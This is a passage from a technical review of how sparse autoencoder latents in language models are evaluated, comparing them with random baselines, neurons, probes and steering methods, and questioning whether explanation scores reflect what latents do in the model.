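| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests over three seeds, covering two models and three layers. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, some real differences would probably have gone undetected.

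The explanation score depends only on the encoder, so the soft-frozen decoder baseline could still learn everything the score measures. The frozen encoder is the relevant null, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. The trained SAE's mean score of 0.90 implies that at least two thirds of its latents scored above 0.7, since no score can exceed 1.

So the explanation score does distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, but 30% of latents with random encoder directions still scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues found that some latents from the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder SAEs had explanations such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". As with random networks, this is probably because the activations themselves are structured, so even a random direction will sometimes point towards a group of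 related tokens. One good latent therefore isn't evidence that training an SAE was necessary to find it.

An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, which averages whether the edit changed the intended fact and whether it left the others alone. Such an edit fails completely on the first and succeeds completely on the second. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to the score for no effect, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is well above it. At layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51, but this similarity is uninformative because editing hardly worked with any of the SAEs.

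The same adjustment applies to probing, where guessing scores 0.5. With five latents, the frozen decoder retained about 85% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and the other two baselines about 65%. For this comparison, Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions weren't entirely random and tended towards those the model uses heavily.

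### How random a soft-frozen direction is

The soft-frozen decoder produced the closest matches, so the critique depends on how much its directions can change during training. They can rotate by up to 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.8), which is not small, although Korznikov and colleagues describe the permitted changes as "vanishingly small".

Let $u$ be a latent's random starting direction and $v$ the direction of a true feature, both of length 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions they are almost certainly close to perpendicular. Training could move the latent to

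$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,v$$

This direction has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its initial direction, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine similarity with the true feature is 0.6. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of around 0.02, so training has aligned the latent with the feature far more closely than chance would.

Of the 73,728 latents, the one that starts closest to a given feature would have a similarity of roughly 0.09 with it, and training could raise that to about 0.67. The soft-frozen decoder could therefore contain recognisable but noisy versions of many features.

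To support their reading, Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation is sound, assuming random starts, and it proves that no latent can point exactly along the feature. It doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6, but such a latent would still count as a failure under the 0.8 threshold they used for recovery in their synthetic experiment, so this objection establishes partial learning rather than recovery.

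Their tests with tighter limits help show how much the partial learning matters. The second column below gives the highest similarity a latent can reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction, which is $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$ for a limit of $\tau$. All the SAEs started from directions drawn uniformly at random.

| Minimum similarity to start | Highest similarity to feature | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing facts |
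| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues stress that probing and editing scores changed little as they tightened the limit from 0.80 to 0.95. But when the directions couldn't move at all, the editing score fell from 0.68 to 0.56 and explained variance fell from 0.69 to 0.43. Most of the editing performance evidently came from the part of each direction that training had changed. A modest learned component may be enough for editing because the random remainder is spread over many directions that have little effect on later layers.

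Probing showed no such drop, and the frozen decoder did slightly better than the soft-frozen ones. A probe uses only the latents' activation values, so the accuracy of the decoder directions doesn't affect it directly.

The training of an ordinary JumpReLU SAE also suggests that the soft-frozen decoder isn't a true null. After 10% of training, most decoder directions still had a similarity of around 0.8 to their initial directions, and explained variance had already reached 0.82, compared with a final 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues infer that SAEs get most of their performance without finding new directions. The result could equally mean that the soft-frozen SAE resembles an ordinary SAE stopped early, which nobody would expect to score like a random one.

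They also consider the objection that latents might represent features in groups, so individual directions wouldn't have to match anything. They reply that in probing with five latents, the best baseline scored only 3 to 8% lower than the trained SAE, and that people who label or edit single latents need each one to be meaningful on its own.

The completely frozen baselines support a narrower conclusion than the one in the abstract. Explained variance, the explanation score and editing all separate a trained SAE from one that can't learn the part the metric depends on, but probing with a single latent barely does. None of the metrics reliably separates directions that match the model's features from directions that only partly align with them. Korznikov and colleagues present the baselines as a minimum check for new designs, and a design that fails to beat them has a problem.

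### Neurons as a baseline

The model's own neurons may be perfectly interpretable, so they are not a null. They are available without training an SAE, so an explanation score is evidence that the SAE *improved* interpretability only if latents score higher than neurons.

In 2023, latents seemed clearly more interpretable than neurons. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic rejected neurons as units of analysis because so many are polysemantic. In their human ratings, the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The latents scored much higher. Cammarata, who started OpenAI's project on explaining neurons, recalls that the project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

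That project studied GPT-2 XL, which Cammarata has since re-examined. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now judges that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons have one main meaning. The network hasn't changed since 2023, so the difference must come from better tools, a different criterion, or both.

The difference in criteria explains an unknown part of the gap between the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B and the 1.7% figure, which are not directly comparable. Having one main meaning is a looser criterion than having activations that a short explanation can predict. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the 90% estimate in *I Can See Everything*, on the blog thezvi. Cammarata agrees that the exact share depends on what counts as one thing and on how far one looks into a neuron's weak activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also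 responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

Better tools account for some of the rest. Cammarata describes apparently unrelated activations of the *Titanic* neuron that turned out to occur where "boat" was the next word. The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer. An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to mix computing and religion when judged by its inputs, but it promotes the same word in both cases. Explanation scores based on activating text would therefore underrate it.

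Tigges and colleagues used the measure closest to the scores used for SAEs. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions from the results. Given these descriptions, a judge distinguished passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues found 90% for trained latents, but the difference means little because agents that can experiment write better descriptions than GPT-4o mini does from a single prompt, and random text is a weak test of precision in both cases.

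A stricter test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. This result also depends on focusing on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that weak activations matter little to the model, since removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%.

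*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing how a model arrives at an output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested selected neurons on practical tasks. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

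According to Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda doubts that such results amount to a full understanding, because one may make sense of part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. The same concern applies to SAE latents, whose explanations also tend to fit strong activations better than weak ones.

Latents may therefore have outscored neurons in 2023 partly because they were easier for the explainers of the time to explain. To measure how much of this advantage remains, researchers would have to score neurons and latents from the same MLP layer with the same explainer, passages and scorer, and treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as Cammarata does. This comparison is not possible for SAEs on the residual stream, which has no neurons.

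## Whether latents with high scores matter to the model's behaviour

An explanation score depends only on when a latent is active, not on how later layers use it. Suppose a latent is active on legal text and a scorer predicts this perfectly. The score would be the same whether later layers used the latent's direction to make formal vocabulary more likely, used it only to predict section numbers, or did not use it at all.

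### Causal tests of explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests both when GPT-2 XL neurons are active and whether the model uses the information that GPT-4's explanations attribute to them. Even for neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, only 64% of the phrases that matched an explanation activated the neuron, and only half of the phrases that activated the neuron matched its explanation.

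To test use, the researchers swapped activations between prompts. They ran the model on a base prompt $b$, such as "The year after 2023 is", but gave a neuron $a$ the value it has on a source prompt $s$, such as "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year to the output, the model should now answer 2001:

$$M_{a\,\leftarrow\,a(s)}(b) = M(s)$$

The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in this way. They therefore swapped groups of neurons with related explanations, such as those about numbers or verbs, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. On most tasks, these groups did about as well as random groups of the same size, though groups with explanations about numbers did better than chance on some tasks.

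Groups chosen by how well their activity tracked the relevant words in the test prompts did much better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity best tracked these words accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. Knowing when neurons were active therefore helped show what they did, at least for large groups, but GPT-4's explanations had lost most of that information. These results concern neurons in an old model, and SAE latents might do better on the same test.

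### Describing a latent by its effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit whose inputs and effects differ. It is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these suggest that the unit promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An explanation based only on activating text would include business but not war.

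They propose two cheap ways to describe effects. The first multiplies the latent's decoder direction $d$, after the model's final normalisation, by the matrix $W_U$ that turns the last layer's activations into a score for each token:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$$

If the latent acted directly on the output, it would most promote the tokens with the highest values in $w$ and most suppress those with the lowest. The second method amplifies the latent on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most, so it also captures effects that pass through later layers. In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

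Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated the latent more on average than the other five. In the output test, the studied model wrote text with the latent amplified, and then with each of two random latents amplified instead. A judge had to pick the text that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

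Descriptions based on activating text usually did better on the input test, and those based on effects did better on the output test. Combining the two generally improved results on both tests, but the best descriptions of residual-stream latents still passed the output test only about 66% of the time. A judge that recognised the effects of half the latents and guessed on the rest would be expected to do about as well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Paulo and colleagues, who found that scores based on activating text correlated negatively with their intervention score.

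In a manual comparison of 100 latents, the two kinds of description were similar for 41%. For 23%, the effects involved a broader version of the concept in the activating text. For another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example, and for 13% they had no clear relation. The researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so divergence is probably more common among latents in general.

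The researchers also used descriptions of latents' effects to build prompts that activated 62% of the apparently dead residual-stream latents they sampled and 9% of those on MLP outputs. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by one token, so these latents may still do little on ordinary text.

### Do SAEs with higher scores steer better?

Steering a model with a latent means adding the latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model generates text. If high explanation scores identify latents that matter, SAEs with higher scores should be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five SAE designs and six L0 levels from about 50 to 820.

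For each SAE, they computed the SAEBench explanation score and a steering score taken from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). A judge rates each steered response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the latent's described concept ($C$), how well it follows the user's instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

which is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0.

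To compare the two rankings, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient. It takes every pair of SAEs and checks whether the one with the higher explanation score also has the higher steering score. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The coefficient $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If three SAEs rank A, B, C by explanation score and A, C, B by steering score, the two rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so $\tau$ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

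Over all 4,005 pairs, $\tau$ was 0.298, which means the SAE with the higher explanation score steered better in about 65% of pairs. The table breaks this down by L0. Its last column shows the same analysis after Wang and colleagues selected the latents in each SAE that steer best.

| L0 | $\tau$, all latents | $\tau$, selected latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
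| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Each row for a single L0 compares only 15 SAEs, and only the 0.54 is clearly different from zero. Of the 105 pairs in such a row, 75 compare SAEs trained on different language models, so differences between the models could explain some of the agreement. The average over the six levels of L0 is 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.36, so the evidence for any link at a fixed L0 is weak. Part of the overall 0.298 may arise because sparser SAEs both have higher explanation scores and steer better.

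To find the latents that steer best, Wang and colleagues amplified each latent and measured how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changed. They grouped latents by the size of this change, tried steering with several groups and kept the best group for each SAE. This raised the average steering score from about 0.15 to 0.34, compared with 0.26 for an earlier selection method. (The paper's headline improvement of 52.52% is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Measured against the earlier method's own scores, the improvement is about 30%.)

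Among the selected latents, $\tau$ fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. An SAE's average explanation score therefore does not predict how well its best latents steer. This doesn't show that the latents that steer best are hard to interpret, because the comparison used the average explanation score for the whole SAE, not the scores of the selected latents.

Noise in either score would also pull $\tau$ towards zero, and the steering scores were very low. The harmonic mean is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0, and at least 1 otherwise, so an average of 0.15 means that at least 85% of the steered responses were rated 0 on at least one criterion.

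A steering score only partly measures whether a latent matters. It measures the effect of adding a direction at a chosen strength, which may be far from how the model uses that direction. The encoder plays almost no part in steering, so a latent that fires at the wrong times can still steer well. The concept rating also depends on the description. The unit that promotes "war" would get a low rating if its description mentioned only business, even though its effect is consistent. A latent that tracks whether the subject is plural might be essential for choosing verb forms but score poorly, because adding it to the activations would not introduce a topic for the judge to recognise.

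### Latents that carry most of the activation

An average explanation score counts every latent equally, although some are active far more often and more strongly than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call a latent's share of the total activation on an input its dominance:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|}$$

Averaging this over inputs gives the latent's mean dominance, $\bar\rho_i$. In the SAEs they studied, which had 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents typically carried 7.8% of the activation on an input, but a plain average over latents gives those ten almost no weight.

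An alternative is to weight each latent's score $s_i$ by its dominance $\bar\rho_i$, which gives $\sum_i \bar\rho_i s_i$. Each of the following invented SAEs has ten latents, one of which accounts for 60% of the activation while the other nine share the rest.

| | SAE A | SAE B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of the dominant latent | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Score of each other latent | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Plain average | 0.865 | 0.805 |
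| Weighted average | 0.69 | 0.83 |

SAE A has the higher plain average because nine of its ten latents are easy to explain. But when SAE A breaks down a typical activation, most of the activation belongs to a latent with a poor explanation.

To see whether real SAEs have this problem, Zhang and Wang sorted latents into quarters by mean dominance and scored each quarter separately. In their test, a judge reads a latent's explanation and three passages, on which its activation is low, medium and high, and has to put the passages in that order. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time. Unlike a yes-or-no test, this also works for latents that are active on almost every token.

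On average, judges ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The deficit appeared in 65% of the SAEs and persisted when the researchers compared latents that fire equally often. It was largest for BatchTopK (5.9 percentage points) and TopK (5.1). Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant difference, possibly because the ones tested had a high L0.

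The direction of this effect is well supported, but its size is modest. Even if the most dominant quarter of latents carried all of the activation, weighting the average by each quarter's share of activation would lower the score only from 63.5% to 61.8%. These averages could, however, hide much lower scores among the few most dominant latents.

Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, a latent in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active latent.

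Some of these pairs write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts, which the researchers call feature sharding. In an SAE on Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the activations on 18 prompts where neither latent was active had almost the same effect on the model's output. Under explanation scoring, they would count as two distinct latents, each with a reasonable description, although they do much the same thing.

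Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only activation. A direction can make up a large part of an activation without later layers using it, like the first entry in the earlier example with number and tense. Weighting by dominance therefore corrects for a latent's share of the SAE's description, but not for its importance to the output.

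### Tests against simple baselines

If SAEs find the variables a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) with 113 yes-or-no probing tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on up to 128 latents, choosing those whose average values differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers trained on the original activations.

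When many methods are compared on many tasks, SAE probes will sometimes win by luck. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would help someone who picks the best method for each task on validation data. On Gemma 2 9B with plenty of data, this person would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result on new data would be slightly worse than without SAE probes. SAE probes did not help with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. In direct comparisons, they also did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or when the test data differed from the training data.

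An explanation that is accurate on English text can mislead about how a latent behaves in other languages. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

The results also depended on the strength of the baseline. On 19.6% of tasks, SAE probes that used every token in the passage beat baselines that used only the last token. That share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token.

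Better reconstruction did not clearly improve probing. Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on practical tasks.

These results are stronger evidence about usefulness than about faithfulness. A linear classifier on the original activations can learn almost any single direction the SAE could contain, and it loses no information to reconstruction error. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give only a small advantage over such a classifier.

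Probing is fairly reliable, and the version with 113 datasets was the most reliable of the six metrics in Chanin's audit. Two other metrics, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, work by deleting latents. When they deleted 500 latents, scores on both got worse as SAEs trained for longer. These are two of the five SAEBench metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, so those two results are weak evidence of practical value.

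*AxBench* compared SAEs with other methods for steering and for detecting concepts. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts per task from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write labelled examples of each. The detection test included passages that used related words in a different sense, so a method could not succeed by matching words alone. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered best, followed by finetuning. For detection, one of the best methods used the difference between the average activations with and without the concept as a direction. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

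The set-up put SAEs at a disadvantage because the supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples, while the SAE had to use the latent that the description was written for. If the description was wrong, the supervised methods still learned the described concept, but the SAE steered towards something else. *AxBench* therefore tests the latents and their automated explanations together, which is how most people would use them.

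In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a safety task. SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training data. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Several of its members had developed the gated and JumpReLU designs, so prejudice against SAEs is an unlikely explanation.

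### A partial reversal on steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels account for much of the SAEs' failure on *AxBench*. They replaced the automated explanations with tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, had given their posts. They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag. They discarded latents that had little effect on the output when amplified, then kept the 50 best matches for each site and tuned the steering strength for each one.

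With these labels, SAEs steered Gemma 2 9B much better than in the original benchmark. On several sites they scored close to LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small set of added weights, though they remained behind prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new labels, probably because tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many automated explanations, and LoRA might have improved too. The result shows that well-chosen latents can steer the model, but not that they steer it as well as finetuning does on the same concepts.

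Steering got only slightly worse when latents were chosen just by how well their activity matched a tag, with no check on their effects. For these latents, knowing accurately when they were active was a good guide to what they did. This fits the neuron experiments, where activity measured on the relevant words predicted effects much better than GPT-4's explanations did. However, the steering result covers only the best 50 matches per site, and a typical latent may behave differently.

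Jørgensen and Hansen also found that SAEs with a higher L0 made little difference, whereas Wang and colleagues found the link between interpretability and steering mainly in sparse SAEs. The benchmark may underrate some latents, because the judge sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to text that clearly matched the label.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. Each starts with a concept that someone has already named, usually with labelled examples, and a method trained on those labels should beat a dictionary trained without them. SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because they produce a list of candidate concepts that a person can read. *Position* recommends this use. Once a researcher has found a concept this way, they can collect examples and train an ordinary probe, so the latent doesn't have to be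 the best detector.

Kantamneni and colleagues offer some evidence for this. One of their datasets labels sentences as grammatical or not, and they found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences where its activation didn't match the label were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the majority vote differed from the dataset's label for a quarter of them. On another dataset, the latent that best separated human from AI-written text fired mainly on punctuation, which led the researchers to notice that the AI-written passages more often ended with a full stop.

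In both cases, they later found that logistic regression on the original activations could reveal the same problem. The SAE wasn't necessary, though by then the researchers knew what they were looking for. They think an SAE, unlike a single classifier, can separate several independent properties that distinguish the two classes. Both discoveries began with a labelled dataset, so they only partly test searching without one.

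Discovery also depends more on explanations than probing does, because a person searching for unknown concepts has to read them. One latent in the same study identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automated explanation was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The probe worked regardless of the explanation, but someone reading the explanations would not have learned that the SAE had a latent for Italy.
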